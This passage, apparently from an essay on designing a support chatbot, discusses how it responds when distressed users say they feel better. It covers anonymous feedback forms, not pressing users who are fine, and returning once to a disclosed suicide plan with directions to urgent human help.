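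The audit needs to record only the version, the channel and the ratings, so the company can keep the answers apart from names and transcripts. But if the answers are anonymous, nobody can help a user who writes on the form that she is in danger. If staff can identify her and intervene, she again has a reason to hide it. A reasonable compromise seems to be a short form about general distress that clearly says nobody will respond to individual answers and tells users how to get urgent help.

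The chatbot still shouldn't question users who say they are fine. When the woman with the hospital appointment types "thanks, I feel better now", it could reply that it is glad, and that she can come back if the worry returns during the night. Asking whether she is sure would keep her awake, suggest that the chatbot doubts her and probably lead her to reassure it again, more firmly. It also shouldn't congratulate her on her progress, because that could make it harder for her to say so if she is still frightened an hour later.

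The chatbot can try to make an honest answer easier before she says goodbye, for instance by telling her that a talk like this often doesn't change much straight away and that she needn't pretend it has. This too is untested, and some users might find it discouraging.

The chatbot should respond differently if "I'm fine" follows a serious sign of danger. If a user described a plan to kill herself ten minutes earlier, the chatbot should not drop the subject just because she ends the conversation politely. It should return to the plan once, directly and without accusing her of lying, and tell her how to reach a person immediately. It can say it is glad the worst has eased and still ask whether she has the means nearby. She may be telling the truth about feeling better, but suicidal thoughts can return within hours, so she may need that help later.
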